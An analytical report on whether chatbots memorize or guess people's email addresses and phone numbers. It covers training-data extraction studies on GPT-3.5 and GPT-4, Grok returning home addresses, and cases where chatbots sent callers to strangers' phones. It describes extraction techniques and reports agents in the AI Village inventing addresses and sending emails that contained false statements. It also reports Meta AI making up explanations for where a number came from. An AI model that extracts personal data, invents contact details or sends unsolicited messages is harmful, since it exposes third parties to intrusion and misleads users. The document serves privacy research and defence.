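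A correct answer is weaker evidence that a chatbot trained on an address when the chatbot could easily have guessed it. In the earlier example, a model trained on Tilda Marrowick's email wrote tilda.marrowick with a probability of 0.55, compared with 0.49 for a model trained without it. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a chatbot trained on the email. If the chatbot answers tilda.marrowick, that chance rises only to 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.49), or 53 per cent. If her address were heron62 instead, a model that saw it once might write it with a probability of 0.018, and a model that never saw it with a probability of one in a million. The answer heron62 would then raise the chance to more than 99.99 per cent, provided that the chatbot couldn't look the address up.

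Wrong answers and refusals are harder to interpret. The address may be missing from the training data, or the model may have memorised it without associating it with Marrowick's name. The developer may also have trained the model to decline such questions, whether or not it has memorised the address.

### Enron addresses in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DECODINGTRUST*, repeated Huang and colleagues' Enron test on the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used about 3,300 names from Huang and colleagues' list, all with addresses outside Enron's own domain. They sent their prompts through OpenAI's programming interface, where the models had no web search. Because the Pile includes the Enron corpus, they assumed that the models had trained on it, but they could not confirm this.

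When the prompt contained the text that preceded an address, GPT-3.5 got up to 5.23 per cent of the addresses right and GPT-4 up to 3.97 per cent. The much smaller GPT-Neo had reached 8.80 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that post-training explains the difference, because the OpenAI models often responded to an unfinished email with an apology that the email didn't contain enough information.

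They also gave the models a name, with or without the domain, and sometimes added other people's names and addresses as examples. The table shows the share of addresses each model got right with the best of four wordings.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5, domain known | GPT-4, domain known | GPT-3.5, domain unknown | GPT-4, domain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.01% | 21.28% | 0.09% | 0.15% |
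| one | 30.85% | 32.71% | 0.21% | 0.27% |
| five | 44.47% | 48.19% | 0.52% | 0.43% |

Wang and colleagues treat the 48.19 per cent as leakage of training data. They point out that GPT-Neo scored 37.06 per cent with the same wording, and suggest that larger models memorise more. But the rule baseline, which has no training data to leak, scored 46.85 per cent on almost the same list, and GPT-4 scored about ten points below that when given one example. Most of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-Neo could therefore come from being better at spotting and applying a firm's address pattern. The researchers allow for this when they say that larger models may understand the prompt better.

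The scores for local parts raise the same doubt. With five examples from other domains, GPT-4 got the local part right for up to 22.25 per cent of people and the domain for less than 2 per cent. With five examples from the correct domain, it got up to 48.25 per cent of local parts right. Wang and colleagues propose that the domain helps the model find the right memory. A simpler explanation is that only examples from Marrowick's own firm show how it builds its addresses.

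The researchers counted an address with the correct local part but the wrong domain as an error, and didn't check whether any of these addresses belonged to someone else with the same name.

The wording of the request also had a large effect. When it was a full sentence with the domain but no examples, GPT-3.5 got 0.21 per cent right and GPT-4 got 18.80 per cent. GPT-3.5 often answered "unknown" or "unavailable", and Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it to protect privacy in response to such sentences. A different wording raised GPT-3.5's score to 5.01 per cent, so the 0.21 per cent figure understates what it could produce.

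Two smaller tests from 2023 also suggest that chatbots mostly inferred addresses from patterns rather than recalling them. When researchers pressed ChatGPT to guess, it named an address for nearly everyone and was right for up to 59 per cent of frequent Enron addresses, but for none of 100 infrequent ones from other domains. In a test of a fine-tuned GPT-4, 10 of 20 addresses were right, but only two of those were hard to guess from the person's name and employer. Those two are better evidence of recall than all the frequent Enron addresses together, because most of the Enron addresses followed the company's first.last pattern.

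*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) offers a possible reason for the failure on infrequent addresses. Models often cluster people who appear rarely in the training data, which limits their ability to reconstruct details unique to one person. For example, a model might group Marrowick with craftspeople at small firms and produce an address typical of that group.

### Genuine details in ChatGPT's output

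The strongest evidence that a commercial chatbot stored personal details comes from *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023). With $200 worth of queries, the researchers got the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, which had no web search, to reproduce more than 10,000 different passages of training text word for word. They couldn't search OpenAI's training data, so they combined four public collections, including the Pile, into a substitute of about nine terabytes and looked for matching runs of 50 tokens. Some of the matches were random identifiers, which a model would be very unlikely to produce by chance.

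The researchers then labelled anything in 15,000 outputs that looked like a personal detail, including phone and fax numbers, email and street addresses, social media handles, web addresses, names and birthdays. Of all the outputs, 16.9 per cent contained a personal detail that also appeared in the stand-in. About 2,950 outputs seemed to contain personal details, and about 2,500 of those (85.8 per cent) contained genuine ones.

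That is a far higher share than in the tests of GPT-Neo, where address-shaped strings outnumbered verified addresses by about 60 to one. Part of the difference is that Makhlouf and colleagues checked only against Enron addresses, while Nasr and colleagues had a large sample of the web. Nasr and colleagues also made ChatGPT reproduce training text instead of holding a conversation, and a phone number in a copied web page is usually real. Their percentage therefore can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot gives a real number when asked about a shop.

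The figure also counts names and birthdays, so it isn't a rate for contact details alone. "Genuine" means only that the string appears in the stand-in.

The stand-in also misses some training text. When the researchers searched the web by hand for passages from 494 outputs, they found matches for 150, compared with 70 in the stand-in. Some of the personal details that had no match in the stand-in were therefore probably real, but the share of real details may not be twice as high, because the search covered passages of all kinds.

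Nasr and colleagues also tested whether ordinary prompting would have revealed what ChatGPT had memorised. They took the 1,000 longest memorised passages that it had already reproduced, gave it all but the last 50 tokens of each, and let it continue. It completed only 3.5 per cent exactly, while a related OpenAI model with less training for conversation completed 75 per cent. Post-training had apparently made the memorised text harder to extract without removing it. The low scores that Wang and colleagues got when they supplied the text before an address may therefore understate how much GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised.

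OpenAI has since replaced these models several times. In December 2024, the *o1 system card*, the safety document for a later model, described filters that reduce personal information in training data. It gave no figure for how much remained.

### Current chatbots that search the web

Test results have become harder to interpret now that the main chatbots can search the web. A correct home address used to be fairly good evidence of recall, because a street and house number can't be worked out from a person's name. Now the chatbot may have found the address on a web page.

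In December 2025, Harrison Dupré's article *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* described a test of xAI's chatbot Grok by the news site Futurism. (Doxxing means exposing someone's private details.) Futurism gave the free web version the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Ten replies contained the person's current home address, seven an old home address and four a work address. In about a dozen cases, Grok returned details of other people, often in a list of similar names with addresses. It flatly declined only once. Many replies also included phone numbers, email addresses or relatives' names and addresses that Futurism had not requested.

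Grok seems to have looked up at least some of these addresses. In *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Sherman (2026) notes that a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal records, is credited in Futurism's screenshots. The addresses therefore don't show how much Grok has memorized. A search that confuses two people with the same name is also very likely to lead to a real household, because an address in a broker's records has usually been somebody's home, whereas a guessed house may not exist.

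Futurism tested 33 names, which is too few to give a precise rate. Even if it had chosen them at random from the American population, Grok could plausibly give the current address of anywhere from about 17 to 47 per cent of people. The test does show that a user needed no special skill to get a private person's address from Grok. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude declined comparable requests, citing privacy. They could also search the web by then, so they probably refused because of their developers' rules more than because they lacked access to the information.

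*ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026), the Gizmodo comparison, found a different division among the chatbots. In May 2026, Novak asked five of them for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave him one of his former addresses and a number he had used for many years but no longer had, adding that it couldn't verify whether the number was still active. Both details appear in a PDF of a records request Novak made to a US agency in 2016, where ChatGPT apparently found them by searching. When Novak asked for another number in California, ChatGPT gave him one belonging to a different Matt Novak near Los Angeles.

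The warning about the old number was useful, but it did not address the risk in the namesake's case, where even a current number could reach a stranger. A user would have needed to know which Matt Novak the source page described.

Grok refused to give Novak his number despite repeated pleas, and it was the only chatbot to mention that he was asking for his own number. Claude refused even after he said he had forgotten it. Gemini also withheld the number, but suggested two email addresses that he had made public. All three could search the web, though Novak doesn't say whether they searched before refusing.

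Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, refused to provide the number but gave Novak's username on Signal, a messaging app. It printed a stock phrase in brackets in place of his email address. Novak describes this as censorship, but many websites show the same phrase to programs that collect email addresses, so Perplexity may have copied it from a page where the real address was hidden.

Novak then reversed the question and asked the chatbots who owned a number that he gives out freely. Gemini correctly named him and the others wouldn't say. So a chatbot that won't give out a person's number may still identify a number's owner, at least when the number is public.

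Grok's refusal in May doesn't prove that xAI had fixed the problem Futurism found in December. Futurism asked for the home addresses of private people, while Novak, a journalist, asked for his own phone number, and Grok recognised that he was asking about himself. Nobody repeated the original test on the later version.

In January 2026, Sherman briefly tested four other chatbots: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI. All four declined a request for "someone's home address". This was an easy test because the request named nobody. Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else one could look. Gemini named several people-search sites, while ChatGPT described such sites in general and named ten only after a further question. A refusal may therefore delay a search by one or two messages without stopping it, though an ordinary search engine would also have led to those sites.

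The students at the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab are running further tests. The lab's May 2026 announcement includes no success rates or information about whether the chatbots had web access, so readers can't determine from it how much of the problem comes from retrieval.

None of these tests measures how often a chatbot gives a wrong phone number for a business, the error that sent pharmacy customers to the man in Pérez Colomé's report. Futurism and Novak asked about individuals, and nearly all the chatbots they tried have rules against disclosing individuals' private details. Those rules don't cover a shop's customer-service number, so a chatbot can refuse every request in the journalists' tests and still invent numbers for shops.

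### Refusing and not knowing

Developers measure how their models handle requests for personal data, but refusing a request is different from admitting ignorance. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, reproduces an example in which a user wants a mayor's personal mobile number instead of the office number. In the recommended reply, the model declines to help find personal contact details. In another example, a user wants the home addresses and other private data of a company's staff, and the model should decline to give private information but offer contact details that are already public knowledge.

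These rules depend on the kind of detail the user wants. A model can follow them and still guess, because it may treat a business number as public without knowing the number. If Marrowick's firm has a customer phone line, the privacy rule gives the chatbot no reason to withhold the number. The chatbot needs a separate reason not to give a number when it has no reliable source for it.

The safety scores that OpenAI publishes don't reveal whether its models have learned to do this. In April 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reported how often the models avoided unsafe output, with 1 as a perfect score. The results for two categories of personal data were as follows:

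| Model | Highly sensitive personal data | Extremely sensitive personal data |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 1 | 0.99 |
| o1 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The later OpenAI *GPT-5* system card reports a slightly lower personal-data score for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. It describes using language models to check replies against OpenAI's policy. A reply counts as safe whether the model refuses to disclose a number it knows or says that it doesn't know one. Neither score measures how often a model invented a number in answer to a harmless question.

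The o3 card also reports that o3 complied with 84 per cent of harmless requests in the same tests, and o4-mini with 81 per cent. Developers want this figure to be high as well, since a chatbot that won't give out a pharmacy's number is of little use. But unless the graders also check the number, a chatbot can raise its score by guessing, as it can on the accuracy benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised.

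A chatbot that doesn't give out a personal detail may be refusing, or it may not have the detail. Wang and colleagues ruled out the second possibility by putting personal details into a conversation, instructing the models to protect them, and then asking for them. They tried 18 kinds of detail, 100 times each. GPT-4 withheld them all under these conditions, while GPT-3.5 disclosed several kinds, including phone numbers and email addresses. When GPT-3.5 did refuse, it sometimes said it had no access to the detail, even though the detail was in the same conversation. A chatbot's statement that it doesn't have someone's number is therefore weak evidence that the number is absent from its weights.

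*FORGETMENOT* (2026) applies a similar approach to commercial AI agents that remember what users tell them. The agents withheld personal details in 69.5 per cent of cases with long-term memory, 68.4 per cent with only what the paper calls persistent memory, and 85.8 per cent in a third setting. According to the paper, the increase should not be treated as a rise in refusals, because withholding a detail is a stronger sign of refusal when the agent still has it in memory.

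The agents cited privacy or safety rules in 31.3 per cent of cases involving identifiers, but only 4.8 per cent of those involving preferences. Gemini cited them most often, at 27.5 per cent overall, and the companion chatbot Replika least often, at 2.5 per cent. These figures concern details that users had supplied, so they don't show how often the same systems would refuse to reveal an address from their training data, or decline to answer when they had no address.

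Testing whether a model abstains when it lacks an answer requires questions that the tester knows it can't answer. With web search switched off, a tester could ask for the phone numbers of firms that don't exist, mixed with real firms that publish theirs. Any number given for an invented firm would be a guess, and the answers for real firms would show whether a model that abstained was also withholding numbers it had memorized. The tester could then check the guesses against public records of which number ranges are in use, without calling anyone. Those records usually cover whole blocks of numbers, so they would be more reliable for ruling a number out than for confirming that it reaches someone.

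## Reported cases of chatbots giving out strangers' contact details

In most cases reported in the press, the user was looking for a shop, clinic or helpline, and the chatbot gave a private person's phone number instead. Three of these cases are known in enough detail to compare possible causes. The model may have reproduced a memorised number, started the right number but got later digits wrong, or written digits that it tends to produce. It may also have copied an error on a web page, a listing from before the number changed hands, or a fake number that a scammer planted.

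### James Gray and the train helpline

In June 2025 Barry Smethurst, who was trying to get a train from Saddleworth to Manchester, asked Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp, for TransPennine Express's customer support number. According to *Meta’s AI Is Handing Out Random Phone Numbers to Strangers*, the assistant gave him the private number of James Gray, a WhatsApp user nearly 170 miles away in Oxfordshire.

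Fabbri reports in *Meta’s Chatbot Shares Private Phone Number by Mistake* that Smethurst thought it looked like a private number and challenged the chatbot. The chatbot called the number fictional, then said it had come from a database, then said it had only generated digits in the format of a British mobile number. None of these answers is evidence of where the number came from, because a model has no record of which training documents led it to write a digit. When a user asks, it generates a plausible explanation the same way it generated the number.

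Gray had published the number on his website. Meta said the number was publicly available and shared its first five digits with the real helpline. It also said it didn't train the assistant on the numbers people use to register for WhatsApp. The assistant may have memorized Gray's number from the web, or it may have started with the helpline's first digits and guessed the rest.

The model probably started on the helpline's number and got later digits wrong, since the first five of the eleven digits match. All British mobile numbers begin with 07, so only three of those five digits could have differed. If the model had recalled an unrelated mobile number, those three would have matched by chance only about once in several hundred cases.

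Gray's number was on a website, which suggests that the model recalled it rather than guessed it. Suppose that a web search would find one in ten of the numbers in service. If a model guessed the last six digits blindly and happened to reach somebody, the chance that the number was online would be one in ten. If the model had learned those digits from a web page, the number would certainly have been online. On that assumption, finding Gray's number on a website raises the odds of recall over blind guessing tenfold.

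Both facts are consistent with the model starting with the helpline's prefix and then continuing with a number it had seen on Gray's website. A system that writes one token at a time can easily make this mistake, because the two numbers share their first five digits. The estimate of ten is weak, though, because it depends on a made-up figure for how many numbers are online, and because Gray may have been easier to identify since his number was online.

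### Daniel Abraham and PayBox

In May 2026, Eileen Guo wrote in MIT Technology Review about chatbots giving out real phone numbers. Her article also covered the research at the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab. In March 2026, Gemini gave Daniel Abraham's number as the support line for PayBox, a payment app. His number had appeared online once, in 2015. Later queries produced other wrong numbers.

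Gemini may have stored the 2015 post, but open models seldom reproduce a phone number that appeared only once in their training data. Makhlouf and colleagues recovered only 1.4 per cent of such phone numbers, even with 315,000 outputs. However, something posted once can appear several times in a training set, because other sites copy it and the programs that collect web pages return to the same page.

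The post may also be a coincidence. Over a decade, many numbers end up online, in a classified advertisement or a club's list of members. If that has happened to one working number in three, finding Abraham's online only triples the odds that the chatbot recalled it rather than guessed it blindly, which isn't much if those odds were low to begin with.

The other wrong numbers are better evidence that Gemini was guessing. If the model had firmly connected PayBox with Abraham's number, it should have kept giving that number, whereas independent guesses at arbitrary digits seldom match. However, the later queries may have reached an updated version of Gemini or triggered a web search that the original question did not. On balance, a guess seems more likely than recall. Comparing Abraham's number with PayBox's real one, as Meta did with Gray's, would show whether it was a near miss.

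### The engineer in Spain

Pérez Colomé identifies the man in the third case only as Fernando, a 39-year-old engineer. In August 2026, a woman who had ordered from an online pharmacy eight days earlier wrote to him on WhatsApp to demand a refund. When he told her he was a private individual, she apologised and sent a screenshot of Google's Gemini Flash model giving his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact.

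More messages followed. A woman whose name and photograph appeared in her WhatsApp profile asked about the price of a gynaecological laser treatment. A man who wanted a used mountain bike sent his height and budget. Then people began to call, one about a mango order in Toledo and another about where to take a car for cleaning. By the end of October the engineer had received at least eight calls and messages. Where he could trace the source, it was nearly always Gemini Flash. The exception was ChatGPT, which gave his number, alongside Cyrillic text, to a Russian man who was looking for work as a cook and had asked about a restaurant.

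Google told the newspaper El País that this might be a hallucination, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026). That term doesn't explain the error, because it covers both making up a pharmacy's number and attaching a number from an old advertisement to the wrong business. The engineer would need to know which had happened to stop it.

An ordinary web search for the number found nothing. The engineer has used the number since 2021 and suspects that a company had it before. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks the chatbots may have picked it up from commercial pages. José Hernández-Orallo of the Polytechnic University of Valencia suggests instead that they generated it without any such record, since models don't choose digits evenly and can produce the same combinations repeatedly. Elia (2026) reports both hypotheses in *ChatGPT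 y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* and notes that nobody has determined which is right.

### Recall of a number printed 300 times

An earlier case offers stronger evidence that a chatbot recalled a number rather than guessing it. Strangers added Rob Price, a reporter who covers Silicon Valley for Business Insider, to a WhatsApp group and began asking him questions in Spanish. One of them had saved his work number as "Meta AI". According to Futurism, the chatbot had told a user to save its phone number to add it to a group, but had given Price's number. People in several South American countries then contacted him, thinking he was the chatbot.

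Price had written roughly 300 stories that mentioned Facebook and printed his number so that readers could send him tips. The model could plausibly have recalled the number because it appeared so often, each time near the name of Meta's best-known product. The number the users wanted didn't exist, and the model apparently gave them one that often appeared in similar text.

Meta said that it had trained the assistant on publicly available information, which might have included the number. Futurism objected that Business Insider's owner, Axel Springer, had no agreement allowing Meta to train on its articles. But Meta could have collected the articles, or copies of them from other sites, without one.

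The messages stopped after Price contacted Meta, and he never managed to make the chatbot give out the number himself.

### Why one number might keep coming up

Price's number came up in answer to one kind of question, but the engineer's came up for a pharmacy, a clinic, a bicycle shop and a restaurant. Any one of these would be easy to explain if the business had once had the number. For example, if a pharmacy had it until 2020, a model could have learned it from the pharmacy's old website and still give it to customers. It is harder to explain why people looking for mangoes or a job as a cook would get the same number.

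The number may have appeared on the pages of many unrelated firms when it belonged to its previous owner. For instance, a company that builds websites might have left its own number in a template that its customers forgot to change. A model trained on those pages would associate the number with small Spanish businesses. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would explain the variety and is easier to check than most of the alternatives.

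The favoured-digits explanation does not require the engineer's number to have appeared on any page. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and begin with 6 or 7, so more than 100 million are possible. If one in ten users who received the engineer's number contacted him, eight contacts would require Gemini to have given it out about 80 times. If Gemini invented a Spanish mobile number a million times in those three months, choosing evenly among 100 million, it would be expected to produce his number 0.01 times. To reach 80, it would have to favour his number by a factor of about 8,000.

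That is less remarkable than it sounds. If a model always writes the same digit in one position, instead of choosing evenly from ten, numbers with that digit there become ten times as likely, and fixing four digits makes matching numbers 10,000 times as likely. A model that nearly always used the same four digits from the engineer's number when making up a Spanish number, and chose the others evenly, would produce his number often enough to explain his calls. It would also produce about 10,000 other numbers just as often, and many of them would belong to people getting the same kind of calls.

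The cook's message from ChatGPT is some evidence against this explanation, because Google and OpenAI train their models separately and both models would have to favour the same number. They may well share some preferences, since they learn from many of the same web pages, but the match would be less surprising if the number came from a common source. The Cyrillic text adds little evidence, because a chatbot normally answers in the language of the question.

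The empty search result is harder to interpret. It is evidence against the number being on a page that is online now, although a search can miss a number that is in an image or has unusual spacing. It is much weaker evidence about pages from before 2021, because a search engine removes pages when they disappear, but a model may have trained on copies collected years earlier. An old listing that no longer exists would therefore explain why the chatbot gives out the number and a search engine can't find it.

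The models gave the same number for unrelated businesses, so it is very unlikely that they guessed it independently each time. Either they tend to produce this number for reasons unrelated to its owner, or they learned it from text that no longer shows up in a search. The second explanation seems slightly better supported because two companies' models were involved, but only one message connects ChatGPT with the number.

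### Bad pages and planted numbers

Retrieval could explain the engineer's case if Gemini found a page that his own search missed. It is a poor explanation for Gray's case, because a search for a train company's helpline would be unlikely to return Gray's website. If it did, the match in the first five digits would be a coincidence. Retrieval could explain Abraham's case only if a search in response to a question about PayBox had returned an eleven-year-old post.

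Scammers exploit retrieval by publishing pages that present their own number as the helpline of a bank or an airline, so that a search tool will repeat it. *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos* (Rueda, 2026) quotes Petrini as saying that Google's AI summaries have shown false customer service numbers of this kind. According to Threevector, Google said it was strengthening the protections for its AI summaries, giving priority to official numbers where possible and removing misleading information when it detected it.

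Planting by scammers is the only explanation that all three cases practically rule out. A scammer wants the victim's call, and gains nothing by sending someone who is trying to reach a pharmacy to an engineer who corrects the mistake. Planted numbers do more damage than misdirected ones, though, because the person who answers is ready to take the caller's money. Stopping models from inventing numbers wouldn't solve this problem, because a model could still copy a planted number from a page it reads.

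A chatbot can help scammers even when it hasn't searched for anything. Dave Gaudreau, a Canadian, wanted to reach Facebook by phone, although Meta offers its users no phone support. heise online's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters* describes the chatbot as leading him to the fraudsters. But according to Willison (2024), in *Man caught in scam*, Gaudreau had already found a suspicious number through a Google search when he pasted it into Meta AI and asked whether it was a Facebook helpline. The chatbot said it was, and the scammer who answered his call told him to download an app.

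In this case the model guessed that a number it was given was right. That is arguably worse than inventing one, because Gaudreau had taken the precaution of checking the number before he called it. A chatbot that had learned never to write a phone number without a source might still have confirmed this one.

### Records that would decide between the explanations

The companies could rule out several explanations in an afternoon if they had kept the right records. Outsiders could test some of the others.

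| Explanation | Record or experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of a stored number | A search of the training data for the number in every usual format | The number appears many times, or close to the name of the business |
| Near miss on the real number | The model's probabilities at the point where the two numbers diverge | Both continuations are likely, and the right one is only slightly less so |
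| Favoured digits | Requests for the numbers of thousands of invented businesses, with web search off | The same number keeps appearing, and the training data doesn't contain it |
| Retrieval of a bad page | A log of the searches and passages behind the reply | One of the passages contains the number |
| Previous owner | The phone company's history of the line, and directories from that time | A business held the line when somebody collected the training data |
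| Planted number | The same log of searches, and the identity of the number's holder | A passage contains the number, and its holder poses as the business |

The log is the most useful place to start, because it shows whether the number came from a web page or from the model's weights. Users can preserve part of this evidence by taking a screenshot that includes any links under the answer, the model's name and the date, which is far more useful than a screenshot of only the number.

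If the number came from the weights, a tester could check whether the model recalled or guessed it by using the exposure measure that Carlini and colleagues developed for planted secrets. The tester would give the model Smethurst's question and the first five digits, then rank all one million possible endings by probability. The top-ranked ending would score about 20. A high score for Gray's ending would point to recall, and a low one would mean that it was an unlucky guess. A model may also rank a memorable ending such as 123456 highly without having seen it after those five digits, so the tester should compare Gray's ending with others that are equally easy to remember.

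Testing whether a chatbot had stored a number requires the version of the model that gave the original answer. Companies replace their models every few months and can block a number after a complaint, so a test on the current version may find nothing even if the earlier one had stored the number. That may be why Price couldn't reproduce his case.

The easiest way to test the engineer's case would be to ask Gemini Flash and ChatGPT for the WhatsApp numbers of several thousand Spanish shops that don't exist. If his number appeared for shops of every kind, a link to one particular business couldn't be the cause. The previous-owner explanation would then hold only if the number had appeared on many firms' pages, which a search of old web archives could check. The test would also identify other frequent numbers, whose owners are probably getting similar calls without knowing why.

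### Agents that write to guessed addresses

In all of these cases, a person read the chatbot's answer and decided to get in touch. An AI agent, a model that can use software to carry out tasks, can send the message itself. It may guess an address and write to it before anyone can notice that the address looks odd.

AI Digest runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies pursue open-ended goals with their own computers and email accounts. In 2025 it reported that several of Anthropic's Claude models had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks, and had invented most of the addresses. AI Digest considered this lucky in one respect, because many of the emails contained false statements and mail to an invented address usually reaches nobody.

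That luck depends on how the agents guess. An address at an invented domain will almost certainly fail, but one that combines a real charity's domain with a common naming pattern may well reach an employee. A better model, which has learned more about how organisations form their addresses, would probably send fewer messages to addresses that don't exist and more to people who didn't ask for them.

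Agents can also look up real addresses instead of guessing them. In December 2025, an agent in the same experiment sent an unsolicited thank-you message to a well-known programmer, who was displeased. Simon Willison found from the project's logs that the agent had obtained the address from public records of the programmer's code.

Automatic error notices could make guessing more effective and more intrusive. Suppose an agent has to reach Tilda Marrowick and tries the ten common patterns until a message doesn't bounce. If it tries tmarrowick first, and that mailbox belongs to Theo Marrowick, the message won't bounce and the agent will record it as delivered. If Tilda's address is heron62, none of the ten patterns will find her, but each attempt could reach one of her colleagues. The agent would need a reply from Tilda, or a page that lists her address, to confirm that it had found the right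 person. The lack of an error notice doesn't even show that the mailbox exists, as the fireworks business discovered when it wrote to the tribunal.

### How many cases go unreported

A handful of published cases can't show how often chatbots give out strangers' numbers, because most of these errors are unlikely to be reported. An error becomes a news story only if the number is in service, the user contacts it and mentions the chatbot, the number's owner tells a journalist, and the journalist decides to cover it.

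Suppose the chances at these five steps are 40, 50, 10, 1 and 10 per cent. Multiplied together, they give one published case for every 50,000 wrong numbers. If the last three are 50, 10 and 50 per cent instead, there is one for every 200. Both sets of figures are invented and neither is absurd, yet the results differ by a factor of 250. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how often users ask for contact details, which only the companies know.

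Published cases will overrepresent numbers that a model produces repeatedly, whether it has stored them or is just more likely to generate them, and underrepresent numbers that it invents only once. Someone who gets a single call for a car wash will assume that the caller misdialled. The engineer became suspicious because the messages kept coming and because a customer could easily send him a screenshot on WhatsApp. One-off guesses could therefore be by far the most common error and still rarely be reported.

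Comparing products on this basis is equally risky. Rueda argues that small, fast models such as Gemini Flash invent details more often because their designers gave up some precision for speed. Rueda may be right, but the messages the engineer received don't show it. If many more people in Spain ask Gemini Flash for a shop's number than ask ChatGPT, Gemini Flash would account for most of the messages even if both made mistakes equally often. The engineer also couldn't trace every message to a chatbot.

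Registers of AI incidents have the same problems because they generally start from news reports. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) classifies Gray's case as an incident that caused actual harm. Its short, AI-written summary names Smethurst but not Gray, so a reader could easily think the chatbot gave out Smethurst's number. News accounts of the case also disagree about whether Gray ever answered a call.

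Misdirected emails probably leave even fewer traces than calls. The recipient can delete the message as spam, and the sender may never learn that it went to the wrong mailbox.

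## What a generated guess means for privacy, law and product design

A chatbot that guesses an address correctly helps an attacker only if the address was harder to get without it. The attacker's gain is

gain = M − B

where M is the chance of getting the right address with the model, and B is the chance of getting it by the best other method, such as a rule baseline or a web search.

Suppose Tilda Marrowick has two email addresses. Her work address, tilda.marrowick@example.com, follows her firm's pattern and appears nowhere online. Her private address is heron62@example.net, at a large mail provider. The table gives invented figures for an attacker who can try only one address.

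| Target | Rule baseline | Web search | Model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work address | 0.45 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Private address, on many pages still online | 0 | 0.90 | 0.54 | none |
| Private address, on many pages since deleted | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The model does about equally well in all three rows, but only the last should worry Marrowick much. A short program guesses her work address correctly nearly as often as the model does. While her private address is still online, a search finds it more reliably than the model. Once the pages that listed it are gone, the model may be the easiest remaining way to get it.

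Published tests mostly resemble the first row. Given a firm's domain and five examples, GPT-4 scored little more than one percentage point above the rule baseline, and GPT-Neo scored almost ten points below it. Tests that supply the text before an address are a poor guide to the gain because, as Huang and colleagues point out, an attacker who has found that text in a public document can read the address that comes next. The gain is much larger if the attacker has the surrounding text without the address, as in Wang and Asokan's test with masked addresses.

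A small average gain can hide a large loss of privacy for a few people. Suppose a rule and a web search together find 500 people out of 1,000, and a model finds 480. By the formula, the model is two percentage points worse. But if ten of the 480 are people whom the other methods missed, an attacker who uses all three methods finds 510. Those ten probably have addresses like heron62, and some may have chosen them to be hard to find. Testers should report how many people only the model finds, as well as its total.

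The comparison also has to account for effort. Some of the home addresses Grok gave Futurism apparently came from data brokers, whose sites a patient person could have searched. If that search takes an hour and the chatbot takes ten seconds, B should be the chance of finding the address in ten seconds. The difference matters most when the person asking is angry and might have given up within the hour.

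### When an attacker can check the candidates

An attacker who has ten candidate addresses but can't tell which is right has little more than one good guess. If something reveals which candidate is right, the attacker's chance of getting the address is the chance that it appears anywhere on the list.

For Marrowick's work address, this hardly changes the gain. The ten common patterns might include the right address with a probability of 0.85, and the model's ten most likely answers might include it with a probability of 0.88. Both methods improve, and the gain falls from 0.04 to 0.03.

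Being able to confirm a guess makes a great difference for the private address. Suppose the training data contained heron62 only once, on a page that has since disappeared, so that each sampled reply has a 1.8 per cent chance of containing it. No address pattern would produce it. An attacker who could recognise the right answer would have a 90 per cent chance of finding it in 127 replies, so confirmation would raise the attacker's gain fiftyfold.

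Being able to check guesses also makes a weakly memorized phone number more valuable. If a model ranks the right ending 100th out of 10,000, somebody who can check candidates in that order needs 100 checks, instead of about 5,000 on average without the model. The same ranking is nearly worthless to somebody who can call only one number.

Much of the protection therefore depends on the companies that hold the accounts. They can give the same response whether or not an address exists, and limit how many addresses one person can check. Chatbot developers have a role too, since Gemini correctly named the owner of a phone number when Novak asked.

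### People harmed by wrong answers

The attacker's gain counts only right answers, so it leaves out anybody harmed by a wrong one. Accuracy scores have the same defect. Suppose two chatbots each receive 1,000 requests for shops' phone numbers, and 40 per cent of the wrong numbers they give belong to strangers:

| Chatbot | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Strangers' numbers given out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
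| A | 700 | 300 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 690 | 20 | 290 | 8 |

A developer who compares accuracy would choose chatbot A, which scores 70 per cent to B's 69, even though A exposes 15 times as many strangers to calls.

Even that count gives every misdirected call equal weight. A hundred calls about a car wash take only a minute each if they go to a hundred different people, but someone who gets all of them may have to give up the number. The content of the messages also matters. The woman who asked the Spanish engineer about a gynaecological treatment told a stranger something about her health, which he can't undo.

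A guessed address can send an email to the person it is about. Suppose an employee wants to complain to Tilda Marrowick about her colleague Theo Marrowick, and a chatbot guesses tmarrowick@example.com, which is Theo's address. Theo gets the complaint, and the employee may never find out.

A false link between a person and a business can harm the person even if nobody calls the number. If a chatbot gives a teacher's mobile number as the contact for an addiction clinic, a parent who has the number saved may conclude that the teacher works there or is a patient. The link can also make someone look dishonest. The pharmacy customer who demanded a refund from the engineer had reason to think he had taken her money, at least until he explained.

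### Whether it matters that the detail was public

Companies often respond to such complaints by saying that the information was already available. Meta pointed out that James Gray's number was on his own website. Huang and colleagues likewise attach little importance to correct guesses that follow a standard pattern.

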